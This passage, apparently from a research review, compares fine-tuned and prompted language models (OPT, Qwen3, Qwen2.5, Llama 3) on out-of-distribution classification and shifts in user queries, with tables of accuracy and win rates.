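The fine-tuned models in BOSS are also far smaller than GPT-3, whose original version has 175 billion parameters. Earlier studies had the same flaw. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) note that Si and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with GPT-3, which is 500 times larger. Si and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a full dataset but gave GPT-3 only a few examples. GPT-3 was more robust, but this could have been due to its size, its pre-training or its lack of fine-tuning.

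To separate these, Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of OPT, a family of left-to-right models pre-trained on the same data. They gave each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, and repeated this with ten sets. The fine-tuned models answered "Yes" or "No" through their pre-trained output layer instead of a new classification head. The OOD test was the shared-words part of HANS.

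The next table shows fine-tuning's lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points, at each size. The columns give the source of the 16 examples.

| Parameters | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Prompting had no clear advantage over fine-tuning in any comparison between models of the same size. Comparing models of different sizes would have made prompting look better, because the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter one by nine points with RTE examples and seven with MNLI examples.

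The large leads for fine-tuning in the middle of the table are mostly over models that had not learned the task from the prompt. The prompted models with up to 6.7 billion parameters all had nearly the same accuracy on HANS, close to guessing. At 30 billion parameters, prompting started to work and the lead disappeared, but only four of the ten prompted runs with MNLI examples did well on HANS.

A second model family, Pythia, gave similar results on RTE, with fine-tuning ahead by zero to eight points. The paraphrase test was uninformative because most models did worse on the ID data than a classifier that always gives the more common answer.

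Mosbach and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to answer "Yes" or "No" generally worked better than fine-tuning them with a new classification head, both in and out of distribution. This fits the suggestion that a randomly initialized head damages pre-trained features. However, the models were fine-tuned on only 16 examples from RTE, and a good output layer matters most when data is scarce.

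OPT came out in 2022, was not trained to follow instructions and could process only 2,048 tokens at once. Current models make much better use of a prompt. The study therefore does not show which method is more robust for a large model today, though it does show that earlier researchers were wrong to blame fine-tuning itself.

### Qwen3 under domain shift

More recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning matters less as models improve. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each prompt listed numbered options and ended with the start of an answer, and the model's probabilities for the option numbers were used as its probabilities for the labels. Both models were also fine-tuned on small samples from four datasets, including SST-2 and AG News, then tested on nine shifted datasets. The scores are percentage accuracies, averaged over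 three runs for the fine-tuned models.

| Test data | 0.6B, prompted | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, prompted | 4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 73.3 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Bank customers' requests (77 labels) | 18.4 | 19.2 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Financial tweets (20 labels) | 27.6 | 38.2 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| Exam questions (4 options) | 43.4 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Average of all nine shifts | 57.5 | 64.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 |

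Fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy by 6.7 points and left the larger model's unchanged. Some of that gain comes from two tests that use AG News, the dataset the small model was fine-tuned on, with different label frequencies. On the three changes of domain in the table, the small model gained 4.8 points on average and the larger model gained 0.2.

The drop from in-distribution accuracy reflects differences in task difficulty as well as domain shift. Choosing among 77 types of customer request is harder than choosing between "positive" and "negative", even for a model trained on many bank messages.

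The choice of fine-tuning data can matter much more than these averages suggest. Li and Wagle, who developed the method, included customer requests in their training mixture, and their fine-tuned 0.6B model reached 54.9% on the bank messages. Saeed and colleagues left such data out and got 20.4% on a similar test. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) reports that training on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt, partly carries over to related domains. But the trained models sometimes failed to follow a completely new prompt when the text came from a familiar domain.

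Fine-tuning still improved the 4B model's confidence scores. Combined with a standard adjustment called temperature scaling, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the shifted data from 18 points to 8 for the 4B model and from 29 points to 9 for the 0.6B model. But when the smaller model classified the bank messages and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of its answers in the top 5% by confidence were wrong.

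### Changes in what users ask

Users also send a deployed model prompts unlike those used to train it. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on queries from one period, group of users or place and tested them on queries from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on queries like the test queries, and judged which were better.

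| Change | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 87% | 2% |
| Different place | 88% | 1% |

The paper's main figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. The two models performed fairly similarly for later periods, partly because the competing model's training data also covered the earlier months. The disadvantage generally grew as the training data got older.

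The results for user groups and places are surprisingly extreme. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions, and the model trained on the matching group nearly always won, so better training answers in some groups can't explain the results. Near-duplicate queries might be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reuse a template, so the model trained on the matching group may have seen almost the same queries in training as in the test.

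Larger models were no more robust in this study. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 89% of comparisons on new user groups, and the 7-billion-parameter one lost 88%. But the measure is relative, and the larger Qwen2.5 was also compared against a larger model. All the models wrote free-form answers to users, so the study is only indirect evidence about classification.

### Scale and generative pre-training

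No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by Roussinov and colleagues, or the BOSS comparison, with the frontier models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from emotion classification. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that three leading systems, given no training examples, scored about one point lower on average than encoders fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test. The gap ranges from zero to 2.6 points depending on how the datasets are weighted. A prompted model that nearly matches a fine-tuned encoder on data like the encoder's training data should do better than it on other data, where the encoder is likely to lose accuracy. This could hold even if the prompted model also loses some accuracy there.

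For the related task of judging answer quality in several languages, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) also favours large models without fine-tuning over models fine-tuned on another domain.

Most of the evidence suggests that this comes from scale and later training rather than from generative pre-training. Saeed and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models that had both learned by predicting the next word. Without fine-tuning, the larger model averaged 62% on the three new domains and the smaller averaged 30%. LLaMA-7B is also generative, but it did worse out of distribution than a fine-tuned T5-large, which has about a tenth of the parameters.

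Instruction training can improve accuracy without a larger model. On the three OOD sentiment datasets in BOSS, with no examples in the prompt and no further fine-tuning, T5-3B averaged 35% accuracy and the instruction-trained T0-3B averaged 48%. GPT-3.5 also had instruction training, which complicates comparing it with BERT or the original GPT-2.

Isolating the effect of generative pre-training would require an encoder about as large as GPT-3.5 or Qwen3-4B, with similar data and similar later training. *BTZSC* (2026) is a partial substitute. It compares several kinds of model on 22 datasets without using training examples from them. The best were rerankers, which are trained to score how well a text matches a query and can also score how well it matches each label. They beat instruction-trained language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and cost much less to run. A model therefore doesn't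 need to write its answer as text to classify unfamiliar data well. The result is weaker evidence about pre-training, because many modern rerankers are adapted from generative language models.
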